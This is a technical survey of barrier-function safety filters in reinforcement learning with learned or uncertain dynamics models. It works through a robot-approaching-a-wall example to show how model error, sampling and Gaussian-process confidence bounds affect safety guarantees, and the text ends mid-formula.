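# Barrier Conditions with Learned or Uncertain Dynamics Models in Reinforcement Learning

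## What a barrier condition asks of a dynamics model

A barrier condition is a test that a controller runs on each action before taking it. The controller predicts the next state, calculates how far that state is from danger, and rejects the action if one step would use up too much of the remaining distance. A system that starts out safe and takes only actions that pass the test stays safe indefinitely. Control engineers developed the idea for machines whose physics they could write down, such as walking robots, quadrotors and cars. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, adopted it in the late 2010s to keep the trials harmless. Prediction is difficult in their setting because a learning agent often has only a rough model of how its surroundings respond, or has to build one from experience. The guarantee of lasting safety depends on how accurate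 that model is.

### Safety during training

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting the policy to increase its total reward over time. It does not know in advance which actions will bring the most reward, so it has to explore by trying actions that look worse than the best one found so far or whose outcomes it cannot predict. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the safety problem to exploration, because an agent may take an unsafe action in search of more reward later.

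A policy can be safe once training ends and still have damaged several robots during training. A penalty teaches an agent to avoid collisions only after it has collided. In a simulator, those collisions do no damage. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, argue that this problem is inherent in learning without a model, because the agent can find out what is unsafe only by interacting with the world. Guerrier and colleagues sort the remedies by what happens to an action during training. Soft constraints leave the action unchanged and shape the reward or the optimisation so that the policy learns to behave safely. Hard constraints change the action before it reaches the robot. Probabilistic constraints limit the chance of a violation, often with the help of a statistical model.

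Many safe-learning algorithms maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. An agent can satisfy this constraint and still crash in one run out of a hundred. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) contrasts this constraint with one that must hold at every time step, and with a chance constraint, which requires the whole trajectory to stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Barrier conditions aim for safety at every step, but when the dynamics model is statistical, they can guarantee it only with some probability.

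### The condition and why it works

A barrier function h assigns each state a number that indicates how close the state is to danger. The safe set is the set of states where h ≥ 0, and h is negative at every unsafe state. (Some papers, including Kushwaha and Biron's, define the safe set by h ≤ 0, which reverses the inequalities.) The number need not be a distance. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) uses a function for a Segway that decreases as the machine tips further from its balance angle and also as it tips faster.

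A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it remains in it. For a system that moves in steps, from state xₖ to state xₖ₊₁, the barrier condition is

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₖ), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

In one step, h may fall by at most a fraction η of its current value. With η = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe. Smaller values of η slow the approach to the boundary and, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes, keep the state further from it.

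Forward invariance follows by a short induction, which *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) sets out in two lines. Suppose h(x₀) ≥ 0. The condition at the first step gives h(x₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(x₀), which cannot be negative because 1 − η is not. The condition at the second step gives h(x₂) ≥ (1 − η) h(x₁) ≥ (1 − η)² h(x₀). After k steps,

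h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵏ h(x₀) ≥ 0.

The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the actions that satisfy the condition, so the condition works with any learning algorithm. However, the inequality must hold at every step for the state the system actually reaches.

A small example shows the numbers. A robot stands at a gap of z metres from a wall, and the agent commands a closing speed u in metres per second. The barrier function is the gap itself, h = z. The time step is 0.1 s and η = 0.1. If the robot moves exactly as commanded, the next gap is z − 0.1u, and the barrier condition reads

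z − 0.1u ≥ 0.9z, that is, u ≤ z.

At z = 1 m the robot may approach the wall at up to 1 m/s, and at 0.5 m the limit is 0.5 m/s. A robot that always drives at the limit closes a tenth of the remaining gap each step, so it never touches the wall. Starting from 1 m, it has about 35 cm left after one second and about half a centimetre after five. With η = 1 the limit at 1 m would be 10 m/s, enough to reach the wall in a single step.

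In the example, the command sets the speed, so it changes the gap immediately. Many robots instead take commands that set force or acceleration. Their actions have no effect on position within the step, so designers use high-order barrier functions, as *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has a positive gap but cannot brake in time. The formal definition of a control barrier function therefore requires that at every safe state at least one available action satisfies the condition.

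### Continuous time

The continuous-time form is older. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace it to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at the boundary. That result gives a controller no guidance inside the set, and a ban on any decrease of h anywhere would stop a robot from ever approaching a wall. The modern condition lets h fall, but more slowly as it gets smaller:

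dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary this becomes Nagumo's condition. Ames and colleagues point out a practical benefit, which is that the same inequality drives the system back if noise or a modelling error has pushed it outside. The discrete form behaves alike: at h = −0.2 and η = 0.1 the next value must be at least −0.18.

Most of this work assumes control-affine dynamics, in which the action enters linearly:

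dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f describes how the state changes when the action is zero, and g describes how strongly, and in which direction, each part of the action pushes the state. The rate of change of h is then L_f h + (L_g h)u, where L_f h and L_g h are Lie derivatives. L_f h is the rate at which h changes as the state drifts along f, found by multiplying the slope of h in each direction by the speed of the drift in that direction and adding the results. L_g h does the same for the push of the action. The robot at the wall does not drift, so L_f h = 0, and each unit of commanded speed shrinks the gap at one unit per second, so L_g h = −1. If α(h) equals h per second, the condition is −u ≥ −z, the same limit as before.

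Digital controllers act in steps, even when the barrier condition is written in continuous time. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) reports that most implementations of the continuous-time method solve for an action and apply it at discrete intervals. Reinforcement learning also works in steps, so the discrete-time condition is the natural one for a learning agent.

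### The safety filter

A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot. It takes the action the policy proposes, u_RL, and returns the nearest action that meets the barrier condition:

minimise ½‖u − u_RL‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The objective is quadratic and, because the dynamics are control-affine, the constraint is linear in u. The problem is therefore a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough to run inside a control loop. With one constraint and no limits on the action, it has a closed-form solution. At 1 m from the wall, the filter reduces a proposed 1.5 m/s to 1 m/s and leaves a proposed 0.6 m/s unchanged.

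The problem can be harder in discrete time. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended control barrier functions from continuous to discrete time and found that the filter becomes a nonlinear program in general, because the action now appears inside h. Cheng and colleagues recovered the quadratic program by allowing only barrier functions that are linear in the state plus a constant. The distance to a wall is one such function, and several together define a region with flat sides.

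Such a filter checks one step ahead. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) criticizes it for ignoring how the present action affects the corrections needed later, since the smallest change now may lead to large ones afterwards. This criticism concerns efficiency, and the induction still holds as long as every later step has an action that passes the filter.

### Where the model enters

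A model-free algorithm can learn without predicting states because the environment supplies the reward after the agent acts. The barrier condition, however, contains h(xₖ₊₁), and xₖ₊₁ does not exist yet when the agent chooses an action. Kushwaha and Biron note that one can evaluate the discrete condition directly from a recorded transition (a state, an action and the next state). This is useful for training, but it shows whether an action was acceptable only after the robot has moved. A filter must check the action beforehand, so it needs a dynamics model to predict xₖ₊₁.

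A barrier condition uses only one number from the model, the next value of h, so the model can be badly wrong about motion parallel to the wall without affecting the test. For the Segway, Taylor and colleagues therefore learned the error in the rate of change of h rather than the error in all four state variables.

How much of the prediction rests on data varies. If the dynamics are known, the filter is an optimisation problem and the induction applies to the real system. More often an engineer has a nominal model, an approximation available before any learning, and the true dynamics differ from it by an unknown residual. Cheng and colleagues write the next state as

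f(s) + g(s)a + d(s),

with s the state, a the action, f and g the nominal model and d the residual. They have in mind nominal models that may be quite poor, such as one of a robot that leaves out friction. At the far end the whole model is learned. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes a dynamics model of this sort as a map from the agent's belief about the state, together with an action, to predicted states, observations, rewards, costs and uncertainty. No physics remains to fall back on where data are thin. Nor need the prediction be linear in the action, since a neural network that takes state and action together can bend in both, and the filter may then no longer be a quadratic program.

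In Cheng and colleagues' formulation, the residual d(s) depends only on the state. Taylor and colleagues allow a residual of the form b(x) + A(x)u, whose second term grows with the action u. *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (2020), by Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, treats the uncertain g as an unknown gain on the input. In the wall example, a floor that slopes gently towards the wall makes the robot drift whatever the command, while a motor that runs 20% fast adds an error proportional to the command.

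If the residual depends only on the state, each transition measures it directly as the difference between the observed outcome and the nominal prediction. If it also depends on the action, a transition gives only the sum of the state-dependent and action-dependent parts. Suppose the robot has always been commanded to drive at 0.5 m/s and has covered 6 cm per step where the nominal model predicts 5 cm. Either a drift of 0.1 m/s or a motor gain of 1.2 would explain this, and the agent can tell them apart only by varying its commanded speed. At a command of 1 m/s, for example, the true speed would be 1.1 m/s with the drift and 1.2 m/s with the gain. The 2020 work on actuation uncertainty reports good performance when the data cover the state space densely and include deliberate variation of the input in the directions that matter.

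### Two kinds of uncertainty

Unless the residual is known exactly, it is uncertain whether an action satisfies the barrier condition. This uncertainty is partly epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and partly aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the system itself. The unknown motor gain is epistemic because it has a definite value that can be learned from varied driving. If the wheels also slip by a random amount at each step, that slip is aleatoric, and a thousand more runs would help estimate its typical size but would not make the next slip predictable.

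Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, observe that an unknown parameter and random noise also act differently over time. Noise is new at each instant, while a wrong parameter biases the prediction in the same way at every step, and the error compounds. They argue that the two call for different actions in control, because an agent can reduce epistemic uncertainty by acting on the system, whereas aleatoric uncertainty may require a cautious controller however much data the agent collects.

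Sale and colleagues add a harder case, structural uncertainty, in which the form of the model is wrong. Fitting a residual d(s) to a robot whose motor gain is off would be an example. The error depends on the command, so no function of the state alone can reproduce it, and more data will not help until someone changes the model. Whether an error counts as noise or missing knowledge also depends on modelling choices. Slip caused by oily patches is noise if the model has no map of the floor, but missing knowledge if the model could learn one.

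*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) concludes that whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on where the data come from. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data removes, leaves this out. In Young's example, an agent can sample from two places. Every observation at the first is a coin toss unrelated to the hidden fact of interest, while a single observation at the second reveals the fact. An agent confined to the first place learns nothing about the fact, however many samples it takes. This matters for a cautious agent because a safety filter restricts where it can collect data.

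Using a learned model in a barrier condition therefore leaves three questions open. How large an uncertainty margin must the filter subtract from the predicted value of h to ensure that an action that passes on the model is also safe on the robot? Does any action still pass after that subtraction? And if the margin is largest in states the agent has never visited, how can the agent collect the data needed to shrink it?

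## How model error breaks a per-step safety guarantee

A safety filter tests the value of h that its model predicts, but the robot moves according to its real dynamics. An action can therefore pass on the model and fail on the robot. The simplest case to analyse is an error with a known bound and no randomness. Suppose that at every step the true next value of h falls short of the predicted one by at most ε. (An error in the other direction leaves the robot safer than predicted and does no harm.)

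### The enlarged set

If an action passes the test, the predicted next value is at least (1 − η) h(t), so the true value satisfies

h(t+1) ≥ (1 − η) h(t) − ε.

At the boundary, where h = 0, this inequality allows h to fall to −ε, so the safe set is no longer forward invariant. A slightly larger set is. Adding ε/η to both sides and collecting terms gives

h(t+1) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η) (h(t) + ε/η).

This is the ordinary barrier condition for the function h + ε/η. By the usual induction, that function never becomes negative, so the system stays where h ≥ −ε/η. Cheng and colleagues proved this result with ε as a slack variable, a penalised amount by which the filter may break the constraint when no action meets it. The algebra is the same when ε is a prediction error.

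If the one-step model error is at most ε, the limit toward which h may decay moves from zero to −ε/η, while the permitted rate of decay stays the same. With η = 0.1, the limit is −10ε. Once h is negative, the condition makes the system recover a tenth of the deficit per step, but the deficit can grow until that recovery equals the error added at each step.

The filter must still find passing actions in the strip between h = −ε/η and h = 0, where an action passes only if it makes h rise on the model. The definition of a control barrier function guarantees a passing action only at safe states, so Cheng and colleagues separately assume that the shortfall stays within ε throughout the larger set.

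### A drift and a fast motor

Take the robot at the wall again, with h = z, a time step of 0.1 s and η = 0.1, so that the filter allows closing speeds up to u = z. Suppose the floor slopes and the robot slides 0.02 m towards the wall in every step, which the model leaves out. An agent that always drives at the limit expects to keep 0.9z of the gap. The actual gap follows

z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) − 0.02.

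Starting from 1 m, the gap after t steps is 1.2 × 0.9ᵗ − 0.2. It is barely positive at step 17, and at step 18 the robot is 2 cm past the wall, even though every action satisfies the barrier condition under the model. If the wall is only a painted line and the robot can reverse, the gap tends to −0.2 m, which is −ε/η. At that gap, the filter commands a retreat of 0.2 m/s, just enough to cancel the slide.

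If there is no slope but the motor runs 30% fast, a robot moving at the limit covers 0.13z per step instead of the predicted 0.1z, so the gap shrinks from z to 0.87z. Every step violates the barrier condition, but the robot never reaches the wall.

| Step | Gap with an accurate model (cm) | Gap with a 2 cm drift (cm) | Gap with a motor 30% fast (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 21.8 | 24.8 |
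| 17 | 16.7 | 0.01 | 9.4 |
| 18 | 15.0 | −2.0 | 8.2 |
| 50 | 0.5 | −19.4 | 0.1 |

After ten steps the two faulty robots are almost the same distance from the wall, and a record of those steps would not clearly show which one will crash. The outcome depends on the error near the wall, where the drift is still 2 cm but the motor's error, at 3% of the gap, shrinks to zero with the gap. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) draw the same distinction in continuous time in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. They call an error vanishing if it shrinks to zero as the state approaches the safe set from outside, and show that the guarantee still holds for the safe set if such an error is small enough. If a small error does not vanish, the guarantee holds only for a larger set, whose size grows with the bound on the error.

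A small η protects against errors that scale with the action but lets a constant bias build up. With η = 1, the drift would carry the robot only 2 cm past the line, because the filter requires full recovery in one step. But η = 1 also allows a speed of 10 m/s at 1 m from the wall, and a motor running 30% fast would then put the robot 30 cm beyond the wall in a single step.

### Input-to-state safety

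The continuous-time counterpart of the enlarged-set result is input-to-state safety. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, consider a controller that orders an action u while the machine carries out u + d, where d is an unknown disturbance. They ask that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − ι(|d|),

where ι is an increasing function that is zero when d is zero. The safe set may then fail to be invariant, but a larger set is invariant, and its size depends on the largest disturbance. If α(h) = λh, the larger set is h ≥ −ι/λ, with ι taken at the largest disturbance. For the wall, λ is 1 per second and the drift is 0.2 m/s, which gives the same 0.2 m as before.

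The theorem has assumptions that are easy to overlook. The disturbance must stay below a fixed bound and act through the actuators, and the inequality must hold on an open region that contains the whole enlarged set. A valid barrier function does not ensure this by itself. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²u, with x ≤ 2 as the safe set.

Doing nothing (u = 0) is safe because x then decays towards zero. But under a constant disturbance of 1, a state starting at x = 2 reaches infinity in about 0.7 units of time. The effect of the input grows with x², so the same disturbance causes a larger error as x grows, and no single ε bounds the error outside the safe set. Adding L_g h to the action pushes the state away from danger, most strongly where the input has the most influence on h. With this term, the state exceeds 2 by at most d²/4, or 0.25 for a disturbance of 1.

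Errors in a learned model do not act only through the actuators, so *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error in the predicted dh/dt directly, whatever its origin. The smaller this error, the closer the invariant set is to the intended one. On a Segway, in simulation and on hardware, learning reduced the worst error along the test run and so raised the guaranteed lower limit on h. However, Taylor and colleagues computed this limit from the error measured on that same run, so it applies only to that run. Guaranteeing safety on the next run requires an error bound known beforehand, and the paper leaves estimating one to future work.

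*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses input-to-state safety because strict invariance may not hold under bounded disturbances to a robot's inputs.

### Restoring the original set with a margin

If ε is known, the filter can subtract it from the prediction before applying the test. For the sloping floor the tightened condition is

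z − 0.1u − 0.02 ≥ 0.9z, that is, u ≤ z − 0.2.

At this limit, the real gap shrinks to exactly 0.9z per step, even with the drift, so the original guarantee holds again. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* proves the general version for a learned model that represents the state with a larger set of features, chosen to make the motion nearly linear. It sets the margin from the model's errors on held-out data, counting only the part of each error that changes h. The safe set is forward invariant again if the error never exceeds the margin and the filter never has to use slack.

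The second proviso matters near the wall. If the robot cannot reverse, then u ≥ 0. Below 0.2 m the tightened condition requires a negative speed, so no allowed action satisfies it. With the margin, the robot enters this region at step 16, 18.5 cm from the wall. If it then sets u = 0, the slope still carries it into the wall at step 26, eight steps later than without a margin. No margin could prevent the collision on this floor, because the robot keeps sliding forward and cannot reverse. Determining *when a tightened constraint still has a solution* requires separate theorems.

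If the floor is actually level, the same margin makes the robot slow down and settle 20 cm short of the wall needlessly. In *Adaptive Deep Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Sweatland, Patil and Dixon (2024) object that worst-case bounds confine the system to part of its safe set in this way.

One can also keep the untightened condition and shrink the safe set by ε/η, so that the enlargement ends at the true boundary. In the wall example, this means using h = z − 0.2, and the condition again becomes u ≤ z − 0.2. The two methods are identical when ε is constant but differ when the compensation varies with the state. *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) contrasts robust barrier conditions, which compensate for the whole prediction error, with input-to-state safe ones, which compensate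 for part of it and accept some violation. Its method combines partial compensation with a smaller safe set that absorbs the violation, and a tunable function sets the balance. Increasing this function makes it easier for the filter to find an action but shrinks the set further.

### Why a filter is hard on its model

Small model errors rarely matter while the policy proposes actions well inside the limit, because those actions satisfy the barrier condition with room to spare. When the filter intervenes, it moves the action just far enough to satisfy the condition on the model, which leaves no margin for error. In the closed-form solution that Xu and colleagues derive for the smallest safe action, the condition holds with equality on the model whenever the filter acts.

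When the filter is active, the action it chooses has no margin to absorb a model error. If the model is as likely to overestimate the next h as to underestimate it, the real system violates the condition on about half of these steps. The size of the errors affects only how large the violations are. The fraction may be higher when the error varies from action to action. A filter that searches outwards from the proposed action stops at the first one that passes, and it tends to reach actions whose next h the model overestimates before it reaches actions that are really safe.

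An agent can break the condition without leaving the safe set, as the fast motor showed, but the violations accumulate if it keeps operating at the limit. Suppose the robot always drives as fast as the filter permits, and its position errs by 2 cm in either direction at each step, with equal chance. The gap eventually varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 4.6 cm, and the robot spends about half its time on the wrong side of the line. An agent that maximises reward often operates at the limit because the reward may lie just beyond it.

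Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the requirement exactly for a noisy system with a learned model. Let ν be the surplus with which an action passes the model's test, and r the largest effect that model error can have on h. Then the expected next value of h is at least

(1 − η) h + ν − r.

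The true condition, which here concerns the average next value of h, holds whenever ν ≥ r. An action exactly on the boundary has ν = 0 and fails this test for any r above zero. Here r is the error in the predicted state multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of h, which is the most that h can change per unit of change in the state. Kaypak and colleagues cap that constant when they train h as a neural network, because a steep h turns a small error in the predicted state into a large error in the value of h. They also train h to leave a surplus on the states and actions already visited, which encourages ν ≥ r on recorded data but does not enforce it elsewhere.

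### A barrier that is valid only for the nominal model

A margin compensates for prediction error, but not for an invalid h. To be a barrier function, h must leave at least one action that passes the condition at every safe state, and whether it does depends on the dynamics. An engineer who designs h for the nominal model has checked this only for that model.

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, and its designer assumes the brakes deliver 8 m/s². The stopping distance would be 25 m, so a sensible h at this speed is the gap minus 25 m. But the real brakes deliver only 6.4 m/s², so the car needs 31.25 m to stop. At a gap of 28 m, h equals 3 and the state counts as safe, although no action can prevent the collision. Perfect prediction of the next state would not help, because the filter would have no safe action left to choose. The robot that cannot reverse on a slope has the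 same problem, since h = z is a valid barrier for it on a level floor but not on a sloping one.

Many guarantees for learned dynamics assume that this problem does not arise. Taylor and colleagues' theorem requires that the barrier condition can still be met after the learned correction is added. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Choi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar assumption about a Lyapunov function, the counterpart of a barrier function for stability. It assumes that a function that works for the nominal model also works for the real machine. *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression* (2022) explicitly assumes both that some sequence of inputs keeps the true system inside the safe set and that some sequence keeps the nominal system inside a subset of that set. The car at 28 m violates the first of these two assumptions, and the violation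 cannot be detected from the nominal model.

The alternative is to learn h as well. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function Under Uncertain Dynamics* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2023) treats a valid barrier and accurate dynamics as separate requirements, and refines both from a conservative hand-made barrier and a nominal model. But when h is trained with a faulty model, the model's errors misplace the safety boundary itself, rather than affecting one step at a time as they do in the filter. *V-OCBF* (2025), a method for learning safety filters from recorded data, compared these two uses of a learned model on a vehicle task whose true dynamics were available. When only the filter used learned dynamics, safety and reward stayed close to the results with true dynamics. Both dropped noticeably when the learned dynamics were also used to train the barrier. The paper attributes this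 to the model generating actions unlike any in the data, which gives the barrier wrong targets. The result fits this argument, but one vehicle task is thin evidence for a general rule.

### Error between sampling instants

Even with an exact model and a valid h, a digital controller leaves gaps between safety checks because it holds each action until its next measurement. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) cites this reliance on sampling as a reason to design directly in discrete time, and reports that robust and adaptive barriers have been studied much less there than in continuous time.

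A filter that uses the continuous-time condition checks dh/dt only at the moment of measurement. Suppose the robot obeys u ≤ 5z, which corresponds to α(h) = 5h per second, and holds each command for 0.3 s. If it starts 1 m from the wall at 5 m/s, it travels 1.5 m during that time and ends half a metre beyond the wall. This happens even though the model is exact and the command satisfied the condition when the controller issued it.

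The discrete-time condition accounts for the whole step and would have rejected that command, but it still tests only the end point. A drone flying at 3 m/s covers 30 cm in a 0.1 s step, so it can be 15 cm from the centre of a pole at one measurement and 15 cm past it at the next. If h is the distance to the pole's surface, h is the same at both points and the barrier condition holds comfortably, even though the straight line between them runs through the pole. A complete guarantee therefore needs a limit on how far h can dip within a step, based on the maximum speed or achieved with a shorter time step. This allowance is added to the margin for model error.

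### Error that grows as the policy moves

The bound ε has so far been a fixed number. For a learned model, it comes from data collected under earlier policies. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and the new policy visits new states, where the model may be much less accurate. Taylor and colleagues list this problem, known as covariate shift, among the reasons learned models fall short in practice.

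The margin in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* is particularly vulnerable to changes in the policy during training. The method measures the model's errors once, on trajectories from random actions or a simple controller, and uses a high percentile of them as the margin while the policy continues to learn. The statistical argument for that percentile requires future errors to resemble the measured ones, and the paper concedes that learning generally violates this requirement. (*Gaussian-process margins and what their probability covers* discusses what such a percentile means over many steps.) The paper recommends comparing the actual errors with the margin during training. This can reveal that the margin has become too small, but only after the robot has taken the step.

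In the same paper's experiments on CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, the filter allowed no violations in any run. On simulated running and walking robots, the measured errors were large, which made the margins large, and the filter often needed slack. It reduced violations in only some of these settings, partly because the velocity barrier was poorly suited to the robots' actuation.

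Sweatland and colleagues address outdated models by continuously updating a neural network's weights while the system runs, with no training beforehand. Their guarantee relies on a bound on the weight error that tightens over time. It also assumes that the effect of the actions, g(x), is known exactly and only the drift, f(x), has to be learned, so it doesn't cover a motor that runs 30% fast.

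## Gaussian-process margins and what their probability covers

A fixed margin has to cover the model's worst error anywhere, so it makes the robot equally cautious in familiar and unfamiliar states. Gaussian-process regression lets the margin vary by state. It fits a function to data and returns a prediction and a standard deviation for each state. The standard deviation is small near the data and large far from it. The filter subtracts β standard deviations from the predicted barrier value, where β is the confidence multiplier. The strength of the resulting guarantee depends on how β is chosen.

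### Fitting the residual

Each recorded transition gives one measurement of the residual, which Cheng and colleagues calculate as

y = s(t+1) − f(s(t)) − g(s(t)) a(t).

Suppose the robot is 1 m from the wall and drives toward it at 0.5 m/s for 0.1 s. The nominal model predicts a gap of 95 cm. If the robot measures 93 cm, the regression target at the state z = 1 m is −2 cm. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) instead learns the error in the rate of change of h, as Taylor and colleagues did for the Segway.

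A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how strongly the residuals at two states are related. The kernel k(x, x′) expresses this assumption as a covariance. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

Here s is the size of residual the engineer expects before seeing data, and the length-scale ℓ is the distance over which the residual changes appreciably. States much closer together than ℓ have nearly the same residual, while a measurement several length-scales away from a state gives almost no information about the residual there. Under the Gaussian process, the residuals at any finite set of states are jointly normal with these covariances, usually with mean zero.

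Given N measured targets, the residual at a new state x then has a normal distribution with mean and variance

μ(x) = k\*ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k\*ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k\*.

In these formulas y lists the targets, K is the N × N table of kernel values between recorded states, k\* lists the kernel values between x and the recorded states, σₙ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the targets. The variance starts at s² and falls by an amount that depends on where the robot took its measurements but not on the values it measured, so with a fixed kernel a surprising measurement does not increase σ.

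With a single measurement, the matrices are ordinary numbers. If s = 3 cm, ℓ = 0.5 m, σₙ = 1 cm and the target is −2 cm at 1 m, then at 1 m k\* = 9 and K + σₙ² = 10. This gives μ = −1.8 cm and σ² = 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, so σ is about 0.95 cm. The predicted slide is slightly smaller than the measured one because part of the measurement may be noise. At 0.5 m, one length-scale away, k\* falls to 5.5, μ is −1.1 cm, and σ rises to 2.5 cm.

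Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to N³, so doubling the data makes the inversion take eight times as long. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only the latest batch of about 1,000 transitions. In *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022) update the inverse as each point arrives, which takes time proportional to N², and suggest discarding points selectively when N becomes too large. However, σ rises again wherever points are discarded.

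### The margin in the barrier condition

For a barrier function that is linear in the state plus a constant, h(s) = pᵀs + q, Cheng and colleagues' tightened condition is

pᵀ(f(s) + g(s)a + μ(s)) + q − β |p|ᵀσ(s) ≥ (1 − η) h(s).

The term |p|ᵀσ adds up the standard deviations of the state variables, each weighted by its effect on h, as if all the errors pushed towards danger at once. Since μ and σ depend only on the state, the condition remains linear in the action and the filter remains a quadratic program. (If the residual depends on the action, so does σ, and the condition is no longer linear, as *When a tightened constraint still has a solution* explains.)

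At the wall, h = z and the condition becomes z − 0.1u + μ − βσ ≥ 0.9z, or

u ≤ z + 10(μ − βσ),

with μ and σ in metres. After the single measurement at 1 m, the limits are as follows.

| Gap (m) | μ (cm) | σ (cm) | Speed limit with β = 2 (m/s) | Speed limit if the slide is known to be 2 cm (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −1.8 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | −1.6 | 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | −1.1 | 2.5 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

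At 0.5 m from the wall, the filter makes the robot retreat, although the robot could safely approach at 0.3 m/s. Nine more measurements at 1 m would reduce σ from 0.95 to 0.31 cm at that distance, but only from 2.45 to 2.39 cm at 0.5 m, so the robot has to collect data near the wall to narrow the margin there.

### One state and a whole run

A normal variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues give β = 2 for 95% confidence. They conclude that the safe set is forward invariant with the same probability, provided the filter never needs slack. But the 95% confidence is pointwise, meaning that it applies to one state, while forward invariance concerns every state the robot visits. The conclusion follows only if the interval holds at all those states together.

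Suppose a run lasts 200 steps and the interval fails independently at each step with probability 0.05. The chance that it never fails is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities and doesn't need independence, reaches 1 after 20 steps and provides no guarantee from then on. Errors away from the wall are harmless, so we can count only the 2.3% of errors that exceed the margin on the dangerous side. If these errors are independent, the chance of a run without failure rises to about 1%, and the union bound reaches 1 at step 44.

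Errors at different steps are not independent, because the residual is a fixed function of the state. If the interval contains the true residual at 60 cm from the wall, it almost certainly contains it at 59 cm too. If a robot hovers in one place for 200 steps, the probability that the interval contains the residual at every step is still 95%. If it passes through ten regions several length-scales apart, the errors in those regions are roughly independent, and the probability falls to about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The probability for a whole run therefore depends on the path, the length-scale and the data as well as on β.

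Correlation also makes a failure more damaging. Where the residual falls outside the interval, it falls outside on the same side at neighbouring states, so the error builds up steadily. For example, a coasting robot might have an unmodelled slide with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step. After 100 steps, the total slide has a standard deviation of 10 cm if the slide is independent random noise at each step, but 100 cm if it is a single unknown constant. *On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics* (2021), by Lew, Sharma and colleagues, criticises learning-based controllers that replace fixed unknown parameters with Brownian motion, a form of continuous random noise, because doing so neglects the correlation over time between the trajectory and the parameters.

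The 95% also depends on how well the kernel describes the robot. It is a Bayesian probability, meaning that if residuals were drawn at random from the process the kernel describes, 95% of them would fall inside the interval at a given state. But a safety guarantee concerns one robot with one residual. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that safe control therefore needs a frequentist bound, in which the residual is fixed and the probability refers to the measurement noise. Under such a bound, if many data sets were collected from the same robot, at least a fraction 1 − δ of them would give a band that contains the whole residual.

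### A bound for every state at once

Castañeda and colleagues use a frequentist bound with uniform confidence. It comes from a 2010 theorem by Srinivas and colleagues on bandit problems, in which an agent learns by trial which of many options pays best. With probability at least 1 − δ, the residual lies within βσ of μ at every state, for every action and for every size of data set, if

β = √(2B² + 300 κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)).

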